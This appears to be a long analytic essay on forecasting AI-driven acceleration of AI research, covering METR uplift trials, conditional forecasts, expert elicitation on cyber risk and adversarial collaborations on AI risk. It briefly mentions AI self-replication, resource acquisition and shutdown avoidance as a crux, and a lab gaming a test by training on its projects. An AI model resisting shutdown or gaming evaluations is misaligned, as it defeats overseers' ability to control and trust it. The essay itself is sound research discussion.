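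The slowdown result is out of date. It came from a small group of developers using old models on code they already knew very well, and that familiarity probably left less for AI to add. Their misjudgment of the slowdown is more worrying, because they were experienced and had just done the work, yet they were wrong about whether AI had helped at all.

### What METR has found since

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase, and by an estimated 4% for the new recruits, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

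METR (2026) thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than it measured, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it, which would have shown a large effect. Another didn't finish any of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the reluctance. Developers who did other work while waiting for an AI agent also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

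These developers seem to have had some idea of which tasks AI would help with. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. People may be better at ranking tasks by how much AI helps than at estimating the size of the speed-up.

By early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the trial method as unreliable, but concluded that recent models do speed developers up materially. METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking separately about speed and value (METR, 2026). Respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. The two can differ because AI lets people quickly do low-value work they might otherwise skip. For example, a researcher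 who uses AI to make a chart in one hour instead of three works three times as fast, but might never have made the chart by hand.

If these respondents overestimated their speed as much as the developers in the first trial, their threefold gain would really be twofold. Nobody knows whether the bias is still that large. It could be smaller now that people have more practice, or larger now that agents work in the background and people lose track of time.

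Counting output avoids relying on memory but requires other assumptions. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before and that AI doesn't write wordier code. Some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

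METR's newest study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem of developers refusing to work without AI by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. That's a large gain between two models released in the same year. But the study doesn't show how much faster either group was than it would have been without AI, and it tested only one task, which had an easily measured goal.

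### Right about the score, wrong about the threshold

Forecasters have underestimated AI's test scores more often than they have overestimated them, while the developers in METR's first trial overestimated AI's effect on their own productivity. In a threshold claim, the first error makes people expect AI to reach x later than it will, and the second makes them expect too large a speed-up, k, once it does.

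Errors about AI progress and errors about its effect on research can cancel out. For example, a forecaster in 2025 might expect AI to do month-long tasks in 2030 and research to go three times as fast as soon as it can. If AI can instead do those tasks in 2027, but research is then only 1.5 times as fast and doesn't triple in speed until 2030, the forecaster was wrong about when AI would do the tasks and how much that would immediately speed up research, but right about the date of the tripling threshold. A colleague who correctly predicted that AI would do the tasks in 2027 but also expected an immediate tripling would have predicted the threshold three years too early.

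Good forecasts of benchmark scores do little to settle the larger dispute. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that someone can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI will replace people. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who has argued that AI that can replace people is decades away. If the two made the same forecasts of scores for the next year, they would learn almost nothing from the results about whose timeline is right.

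Current models can score highly on tests and still be unable to replace people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it would expect of an employee. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find the upper limit of the model's abilities. Yet METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and in a more open-ended task saw it make poor choices about what to measure. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

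*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. That range is too wide to show whether a forecast of 1.3 or 2.5 times was closer.

In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon by the end of the year was 24 hours. By March, Cotra considered this much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's November update suggests about 40 hours, on a changed set of tasks, so the first guess was too low and the second looks too high. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. Unless this happens in December, that forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01. Someone who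 predicted a 40-hour horizon exactly, but concluded from it that near-full automation was 60% likely, would get a worse score of 0.36.

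## What is learned by asking for forecasts conditional on a test result?

People can predict a test score well and still misjudge what follows from it, so it makes sense to ask about the two separately. A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that some other event has happened. If organisers ask everyone to assume that AI has passed a certain test, the answers no longer depend on how soon each person expects that to happen. They differ only on p, the chance that research will then speed up by a stated factor.

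### The pilot study

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. Five of the experts had a relevant advanced degree or had done machine-learning research, and all eight had some experience forecasting AI trends. The organisers asked how likely AI progress was to triple in speed, first with no assumptions and then assuming that AI had matched top human researchers on various tests by 2027.

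They defined threefold acceleration as effective compute growing, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. "Threefold" therefore refers to the speed of progress, not the amount of compute. For example, if effective compute had grown tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in those six years, and matching that in two years would take a thousandfold increase each year.

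Someone still has to judge how much compute the older methods would have needed to match a newer model. Under the definition, an imaginary team has about three months to adapt the older methods to the larger scale. A hypothetical panel of experts then compares the models' economic value, using benchmarks and other evidence. Unlike training loss, this comparison counts gains from later stages of training, such as teaching a model to reason. Both groups thought these later stages were the part of AI development most likely to speed up, and that a big acceleration in chip supply was unlikely.

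The median answers were:

| What forecasters assumed | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers at open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI scores above human level on RE-Bench's day-long tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Above 50% | Some much more sceptical |

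The deadline may have kept these numbers low. A two-year period that ends before 2029 has to begin before 2027, so the last period that counts is about to start. If progress runs at twice the 2018–2024 rate throughout 2027, it will have to run at four times that rate in 2028 for the period to qualify. A forecaster who thought that AI would master month-long projects in late 2027, and that progress would triple a year later, should have given a low probability. A low answer could therefore come from someone who expects AI to transform research, but slightly too late to meet the deadline.

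### Which test is worth running?

A test result that people already expect can't change their minds much. The probability of acceleration given a result can't be higher than the original probability of acceleration divided by the probability of the result. Someone who gives acceleration an 8% chance and is 90% sure that AI will beat human experts on RE-Bench can therefore go no higher than 8.9% when it does.

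Many participants did expect that result by 2027. One thought a score of 1.4, roughly the average of the best human scores, was very likely, and another gave it at least a 50% chance. In February 2025, ten forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus expected a best score of about 1.45 by the end of that year. The actual best was 1.13, so the result was less certain than it seemed. Another participant's reason for not being impressed by RE-Bench was that it doesn't seem to test novelty or open-ended planning.

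The month-long projects were different, at least for the superforecasters. By the bound above, anyone who moves from 8% to 18% must have given the result at most a 44% chance. They must also lower their probability if AI fails. This follows from the law of total probability, which says that a forecast made before a test is the average of the forecasts for a pass and a fail, weighted by how likely each is:

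P(acceleration) = q × P(acceleration if AI passes) + (1 − q) × P(acceleration if AI fails)

Suppose a forecaster puts q, the chance that AI passes, at 30%. Then 0.08 = 0.3 × 0.18 + 0.7 × P(acceleration if AI fails), so the probability of acceleration if AI fails must be about 3.7%. A forecaster who would raise their forecast to 18% if AI passes but keep it at 8% if AI fails is contradicting themselves.

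These numbers also give a rough value for the test. Without it, the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.0736. Knowing the result would lower that to 0.0693, an improvement of about 6%. For a forecaster who also starts at 8%, is 90% sure that AI will pass RE-Bench, and would rise to 8.5% if it did, the improvement is only 0.3%. The month-long test is therefore worth about twenty times as much, but it's also far more expensive, because human researchers have to spend a month on each project for comparison. Even the month-long test leaves the forecaster nearly as uncertain as before, on average.

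The most informative condition for the experts was a panel agreeing that AI can replace human researchers. But a panel would probably agree only after seeing AI do most of the research, and by then progress might already have accelerated. Conditions closer to the outcome are more informative but provide less warning.

### Would the result bring the two groups together?

If AI proves able to compete with humans on month-long projects, the gap between experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts of acceleration shrinks from 12 percentage points to 2.5. METR concluded that learning the result "resolves most of their disagreement", but a fail could widen the gap. For example, an expert and a superforecaster might hold their groups' median views and both give AI a 30% chance of passing. If AI then fails, the superforecaster's forecast drops to 3.7% while the expert's stays at 19.8%, a gap of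 16 points. Weighted by the chance of each result, the average gap is still 12 points.

If two people agree on how likely each test result is, they can't expect the result to narrow the gap between their forecasts on average, because each person's conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each result, must average to their current forecast. A test can be expected to narrow the gap only if they disagree about how likely each result is.

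A crux is a question whose answer would move two disagreeing people towards each other. In the best case, they would agree completely once they saw the result. Suppose both people think that acceleration has a 20% chance if AI passes and a 2% chance if it fails, but one is 90% sure that AI will pass and the other puts it at 30%. Their overall forecasts are then about 18% and 7%, close to the real medians. METR's conclusion would be right if the pilot's participants were like this. To find out whether they were, you need each person's probability that AI will pass and their forecast for what happens if it fails.

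You can't recover these from the group medians, because the median forecaster may be a different person under each assumption. Suppose three forecasters all give AI a 50% chance of passing. One thinks acceleration has a 60% chance if AI passes and none if it fails, which makes 30% overall. The other two think the test is irrelevant and say 10% and 20% whatever the result. The group's median is 20% before the test, 20% if AI passes and 10% if it fails. No one who gave AI a 50% chance of passing could consistently hold all three views. So some experts in the pilot may have found the month-long test very informative, even though their median barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%.

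### What assuming acceleration did not settle

The two groups were much further apart on what AI would do to society. The organisers asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. For each event, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%.

Both groups raised their probabilities by similar ratios when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration of AI research. But tripling 0.3% gives 0.9%, while tripling 18% gives 54%, so the gap didn't close. Most of this disagreement must therefore be about what happens after AI research speeds up.

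Some of the gap may also come from how forecasters interpreted the assumption. Experts generally took threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, which they expected to change energy use massively. Superforecasters were split on whether it did, and they thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme outcomes. Asking everyone to assume both the acceleration and a specific level of AI ability would show how much of the gap comes from these different interpretations.

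### A conditional forecast isn't a causal claim

A superforecaster who raises the probability of acceleration from 8% to 18% if AI passes the test is treating the pass as evidence, not as a cause. Success at month-long projects is a sign that AI has become good at research, and that ability would speed things up. So the 18% forecast would no longer apply if a lab got a pass by training its model on the test's own projects, and refusing to run the test wouldn't make acceleration any less likely.

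The difference between what a condition indicates and what it causes matters most when the condition is a policy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices, because an unconditional probability of, say, 20% doesn't help a government decide what to do. This is good advice, but simply asking how likely acceleration is if a government restricts AI training can mislead. Governments are more likely to impose restrictions when progress is alarmingly fast, so forecasters could correctly give acceleration a higher probability with restrictions than without them, even if they think restrictions slow AI down. One remedy is to ask what would happen if a coin toss decided whether the government acted, because the policy would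 then not be evidence of how fast AI was already moving.

### From a security benchmark to a risk estimate

The closest work in another field is on cyberattacks. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used the IDEA protocol to connect scores on Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity competition tasks, to the chance of a successful attack. In its scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing emails to a large company and then tries to install malware. The experts estimated only the malware step. Professional forecasters had put that step's chance of success without AI at 25%.

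At a two-hour online workshop, the experts looked at five Cybench tasks. The fastest human team had taken 7 minutes to solve the easiest and five and a half hours to solve the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the attackers' chance of success with help from an AI model that could solve that task but nothing harder. They then discussed their estimates for five minutes and revised them. They thought models available at the time raised the chance to 30–35%, and a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

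That second range is wide because the organisers had split the experts into two groups, which came to different conclusions. Group A thought many criminals have limited skills, so a model that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought competition tasks are isolated puzzles, whereas real malware involves many connected problems. This disagreement is essentially the same as the one about whether METR's tasks resemble real research.

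Discussion within the groups seems to have widened the gap between them. On the fourth task, Group A's average rose from 52% to 58% after discussion, while Group B's went from 34% to 33%. The published table has estimates for this task from only three people in Group A and two in Group B. Still, if the organisers had run a single group, they might have reported 58% or 33% without learning that equally qualified people could settle on the other number.

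Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap", and argue that building more competition tasks won't close it. They prefer tests that more closely resemble the real activity, such as trials that measure how much AI helps people do it. Some of the disagreement had simpler causes. Experts asked whether the model could solve a task every time or only once, and how good the company's defences were. The organisers dropped the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question.

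The same group, at the nonprofit SaferAI, then extended the method to whole attacks. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) want to make claims such as "if a model scores above x, we can be 90% confident that yearly damage will exceed $1 billion". Such a claim has the same form as a threshold claim about AI research, with damage in place of speed. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success at each step and the damage they do.

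Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one of the nine scenarios. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates of AI's effect also diverged more as the assumed AI ability increased. The same would probably happen with AI research, where the abilities that matter most are ones nobody has seen yet. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

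### Why not ask about the outcome directly?

One objection to these models is that organisers could instead describe an AI model to the experts and ask how much damage it will do. Multiplying many small estimates also multiplies their errors. If an analyst overestimates each of six factors by 20%, the product will be about three times the true value. A model that treats its factors as independent also leaves out how they affect each other. If an attack turns out to be very profitable, more criminals will try it, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. An expert answering one overall question can take this into account.

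The SaferAI researchers reply that narrow questions are easier for experts to answer and get everyone to imagine the same scenario. The remaining differences are then real disagreements about the facts, and the model shows which step they concern. But the researchers concede they don't know whether the better answers on each step make up for what is lost in combining them. They would like to collect both step-by-step and overall estimates, and use the overall ones to check the models.

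Some also favour narrow questions because experts agree on them more easily. Critics rightly reply that experts who agree about every step but not about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together. An organiser who asks only about the steps and combines the answers with their own formula hides that disagreement. In AI research, the steps might be labour uplift, the importance of chips and the returns to research. A forecaster who thinks some experiments can't be hurried may accept reasonable values for all three and still reject the speed-up they imply.

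Halstead and Righetti (2026) used both approaches in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the research organisation GovAI on malware that spreads by itself and destroys data. They argue that the main obstacle for attackers is writing an "elite exploit", which takes over widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. With the Forecasting Research Institute, they asked experts and superforecasters to assume a study had found that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write an elite exploit in three months. Twenty-one people answered in mid-2025, and 17 in a second wave that winter.

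Halstead and Righetti's model multiplies attackers' ability, their willingness to attack and the damage. In the model, the assumed test result adds roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. Respondents' direct estimates of the risk rose about three- to fivefold, and their median for total yearly damage reached tens of billions of dollars. The authors, experts and superforecasters broadly agreed on the size of the risk, though they disagreed strongly about states' willingness to attack and mid-level attackers' ability. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because respondents had read a short version of the report and the model used the authors' own damage figures.

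Comparisons like this also look more dramatic than METR's because they use a different baseline. Halstead and Righetti compare the assumed result with a world in which AI stops improving, while METR compared it with the forecasters' overall forecast, which already allowed for the chance of a pass. For the superforecaster in the earlier example, a pass makes acceleration 2.25 times as likely as in the overall forecast (8%), but almost five times as likely as after a fail (3.7%). The choice of baseline also matters when interpreting GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which estimates that a hypothetical test result could raise the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%.

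The worm study also shows an advantage of conditional forecasts. The median expert thought AI would reach the assumed ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster said 2029. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was then so much better at writing exploits that Halstead and Righetti thought both dates looked too late. But the respondents' estimates of what would happen if AI had the ability could still be right.

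### Panels made of language models

Expert panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried replacing the experts with AI. In *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), five copies of a language model play different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They answer in Delphi rounds, giving written reasons, and another copy acts as the organiser.

Lorenz and Fritz first had panels predict how well AI agents had scored on three security benchmarks. The two strongest models they used, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the predictions lost most of this accuracy. The panels were relying on what they knew about particular AI systems, which would be little help in forecasting systems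 that don't exist yet.

They then repeated the Cybench workshop. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 points, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Nobody knows the true answers, so the panel's closeness to Group A doesn't mean that it was more accurate than the people. The Claude panel gave higher estimates than either human group.

Five copies of a model are not a substitute for five experts. In a repeat of SaferAI's later study, copies playing different specialists differed by only 2.4 points before seeing each other's answers and 0.5 points afterwards. Different models playing the same specialist still differed by 4.4 points afterwards. A panel run on a single model will look far more certain than it should. Murray and colleagues also found that language models were less uncertain than human experts and tended to predict smaller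 effects on quantities. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AI systems now forecast better than the public but not as well as the best human forecasters.

For now, language models may be most useful for finding badly worded questions. One question in the ransomware study asked how much attackers would get from a victim who pays, and the background material listed an average payment of $550,000 and a 30% chance of being paid. Four of the five copies on each panel multiplied the two. Lorenz and Fritz spotted this in the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. Doing the same with human experts would have meant reconvening them.

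### What 18 people can show

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which governments use as a summary of the evidence, quotes the pilot's figures of 20%, 8% and 18%. The passage describes the study as a pilot but doesn't mention that it had only 18 participants. It also says that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%", although the experts' median started at 20% and hardly changed.

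Eight people are too few to show what experts in general think. Even if they had been a random sample, a range would have to stretch from their second-lowest answer to their second-highest to have a 93% chance of containing the median of all such experts. And METR reports that participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude. The 12-point gap between the groups, and its near disappearance, might not appear in a second survey.

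A small survey can show which questions deserve a larger one. A few respondents are enough to show that RE-Bench is a poor basis for a threshold if many forecasters expect AI to pass it anyway, or that "threefold acceleration" suggests artificial general intelligence to some readers and not to others. The month-long projects also emerged from the pilot as a promising candidate for a crux.

A larger version of the pilot is feasible. The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel has 339 experts. If they were a random sample, the median of the wider population would probably fall within roughly the middle tenth of their answers. The panel has already answered a set of questions about whether AI-driven research could lead to an explosion in capabilities, described in the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. Conditional questions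 also work with more people than the pilot had. For the institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic given various results on tests of language models.

The question about month-long projects is most worth repeating, with a later deadline and several sizes of speed-up. Each participant should also say how likely AI is to pass and what they would believe if it failed. The organisers could then check whether each person's answers are consistent and whether each result would bring the groups closer together or move them further apart. They should also vary the order of the assumptions, because some participants in the Cybench workshop felt inclined to raise their estimates with every harder task. They could leave out RE-Bench, and the question about social effects should describe more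 clearly what AI can do in the imagined world.

More participants won't help if they misunderstand the questions. METR considers this the worst problem with surveys, since people struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions accurately. A question about effective compute over a two-year window is more complicated than most. Halstead and Righetti twice tested their wording on a few people and revised it before starting the main survey. A study of several hundred experts would need at least that much preparation, because it would be hard to ask all of them afterwards what they had meant.

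## Do opposing experts agree after exchanging arguments?

Surveys collect experts' beliefs without making the experts answer one another. A long, honest argument might bring them closer to agreement, and a 1976 theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to support this. He proved that, under certain conditions, two rational people who know each other's probabilities can't disagree.

### Aumann's theorem

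*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, a paper on group decisions, sets out Aumann's conditions under which people's posteriors, the probabilities they give after seeing the evidence, must be equal. The people must have identical priors, the probabilities they give before seeing the evidence. Their posteriors and their rationality must also be common knowledge, which means that each person knows them, each knows that the others know them, and so on without end.

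Suppose a lab researcher and an academic both start at 50% that AI progress will triple in speed once AI can do month-long projects. Each then studies independent evidence of a kind that points the right way 80% of the time. The lab researcher's evidence is favourable and the academic's is unfavourable, so they move to 80% and 20%. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out which way the other's evidence pointed. The two pieces of evidence cancel out, so both return to 50% without the lab researcher revealing anything confidential. If both had seen favourable evidence, they would each go from 80% to 94%, rather than staying at the average of their estimates.

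If the academic had started at 10%, the evidence would still cancel out, but the lab researcher would end at 50% and the academic at 10%. Neither would have made a mistake, and they would have no evidence or arguments left to share.

The paper on group decisions calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and it certainly is for AI research. Someone who pictures an "explosion" and someone who pictures a "fizzle" behave much like people with different priors. The other conditions are doubtful too. Whatever stops people from sharing data may also stop their honest probabilities from becoming common knowledge. An academic may suspect that a lab encourages its staff to exaggerate to impress investors, while the lab's staff may think that academics criticise out of habit, and so learn nothing from their low numbers. So if two experts still disagree after a long argument, that doesn't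 mean one of them is being unreasonable.

### Opponents who design a test together

In an adversarial collaboration, opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). Barbara Mellers helped establish the method in 2001, when she arbitrated between two other psychologists, Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig. The two disagreed about whether thinking in frequencies eliminates the conjunction effect, the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone.

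In a larger case, the Cogitate Consortium tested two theories of consciousness on 256 people and published the results in 2025. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the frontal cortex playing a major part. Integrated information theory locates consciousness mainly in a densely connected region at the back of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions beforehand, and some of each theory's predictions failed. The researchers didn't find the lasting synchrony at the back of the brain that integrated information theory predicted, or the burst of frontal activity that workspace theory predicted when an image disappeared. Neither side gave up its theory, and each stressed the predictions that had held and offered explanations for those that hadn't.

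*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from another adversarial collaboration, gives a reason why such results are easy to dismiss. The opponents need an experiment for which every theory makes a prediction. A theory that wasn't built for that experiment needs extra assumptions to make one, so its supporters aren't very confident in it. The experiment they settle on may also test only a side issue. AI benchmarks have the same weakness. A sceptic who thinks that automation depends on open-ended judgment can predict a score on RE-Bench, but has little reason to change their mind when AI passes.

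Sometimes the test shows that the opponents were asking a bad question. *An Adversarial Collaboration on the Rigidity-of-the-Right, Rigidity-of-Extremes, or Symmetry* (Bowes and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies of 6,181 people in the US. They tested whether conservatives, people at both political extremes, or neither group are worse at changing their beliefs to fit evidence. According to the paper's subtitle, the answer depends on the question.

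In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars from 13 such projects how their collaborations had gone. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers the researchers classed as complicated. Nobody thought the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough. One person who had arbitrated several projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but didn't think the results had justified it.

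The scholars did learn from collaborating, though. One team found that its own choice of analysis had partly caused the contradiction it set out to explain. Most of the scholars thought the work was better than their other research, and 27 of the 29 would collaborate this way again, some only under particular conditions. The sample is favourable because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Even these scholars rarely changed sides, so it would be optimistic to expect a joint project on AI to end with one camp conceding.

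### The 2022 tournament

Although the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded persuasive arguments, superforecasters and AI experts barely changed each other's estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century. The experts put it at roughly 3%, far higher than the superforecasters did. The two groups often agreed about AI developments over the next few years.

Participants who were most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. That violates one of Aumann's conditions, because people can't learn from each other's probabilities if they are wrong about what those are.

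The blogger Scott Alexander suggested a simpler explanation for the lack of change in participants' views. Many of them had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and they had only a couple of months to absorb them alongside a dozen other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute could test this by giving people who disagreed a single subject and more time.

### Eight weeks on one disagreement

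*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute had 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants read, forecast and argue online and on video calls for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project. The median was 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned.

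A sceptical group and a concerned group argued about the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even these changes overstate the effect of the arguments, because three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

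Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. There were few participants, and they may have been harder to persuade than most experts because the organisers picked them for their strong disagreement. But they had much more time than any expert panel is likely to get.

### How to score a crux

The participants also looked for cruxes, which were questions, most of which would resolve by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question on its value of information, which is how much the answer should change one person's belief on average, and its value of discrimination, which is how much the answer should change the gap between two people's beliefs. They expressed each score as a percentage of its maximum. For value of information, the maximum is how much someone would learn from being told for certain whether the catastrophe happens.

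The usual way to measure information starts from a person's uncertainty, which is zero at 0% and 100% and greatest at 50%:

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

If q is the chance that the crux resolves yes, then

information = H(p) − [q × H(p if yes) + (1 − q) × H(p if no)]

An oracle would remove all the uncertainty, so dividing by H(p) gives the percentage of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who starts at 25% and has a question with a 20% chance of resolving yes. A yes would lower their forecast to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%. This question scores about 5% of the maximum. A sceptic at 1% might have a question with the same chance of a yes, where a yes would raise their forecast to 3.37% and a no would lower it to 0.41%. That question scores about 9%, although neither answer would move the forecast by more than a few percentage points.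 At least half the participants in each group had a question that scored 5–10% or more.

The two groups tended to find different questions informative. The concerned would learn most from progress in alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics would learn most from new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A question can therefore be very informative to one side but barely help resolve the disagreement between them.

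One of the best questions for closing the gap was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a demonstration would worry the sceptics, who weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments, while years of progress without one would reassure the concerned. But for the median pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

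### Why 2030 comes too soon

Both the concerned group and the sceptics gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups gave similar chances of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, with the concerned group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

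Much of the dispute was about how quickly AI would transform the world and whether society would respond in time. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned experts started from what has happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived. Neither view helps much in predicting what will happen in 2030 in particular. Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects turned out to be weak cruxes.

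One of the more informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers in this way can be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that they have seen good evidence. But if everyone waits for their colleagues to change their minds first, no one will change theirs.

Disputes about AI research automation should be easier to settle. A threefold acceleration could come within a few years, and a test of month-long research projects is much closer to that outcome than any test is to extinction. The 5% figure is still a reason not to assume that a question matters to both sides just because both discuss it.

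### A Delphi study of 272 experts

Disagreement also remained after anonymous rounds with many more people. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw each other's reasons and the spread of answers. Of the 272, 214 finished all three rounds.

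The published results show how much the experts agreed at the end, but not how much the spread of their answers narrowed over the rounds, so we can't tell whether exchanging reasons brought anyone closer to agreement. The survey form also came pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, which made it easy to leave them unchanged.

The experts agreed most at the extremes. When they rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk, they reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable" and only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference comes from the definition of consensus, which required 90% of the answers to be within one point of the median and most to be exactly on it. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, more than half the answers must be 5s, but a median of 3 doesn't require most answers to be 3s.

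The experts disagreed most about catastrophes, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For one of the risks, AI with dangerous capabilities (including the ability to develop AI), their average probability of a catastrophe within five years was 21.5%. The 95% interval for that average was 17% to 26%, but individual experts differed far more. Saeri and colleagues conclude that on such questions Delphi "exposes rather than resolves" disagreement.

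Saeri and colleagues also distinguish disputes about facts, such as who is exposed to a risk, from disputes about who ought to deal with it. Better evidence could settle the factual disputes, but even a measurement of research speed that everyone accepts can't show whether a company should have to pause when progress doubles. They suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that Delphi couldn't, which seems optimistic given what happened in 2023.

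### What the best-known opponents agree on

At the CSET workshop in July 2025, participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. This led to a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought the two sides together and wrote the first draft. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen signed for *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan signed for the view that AI is a normal technology.

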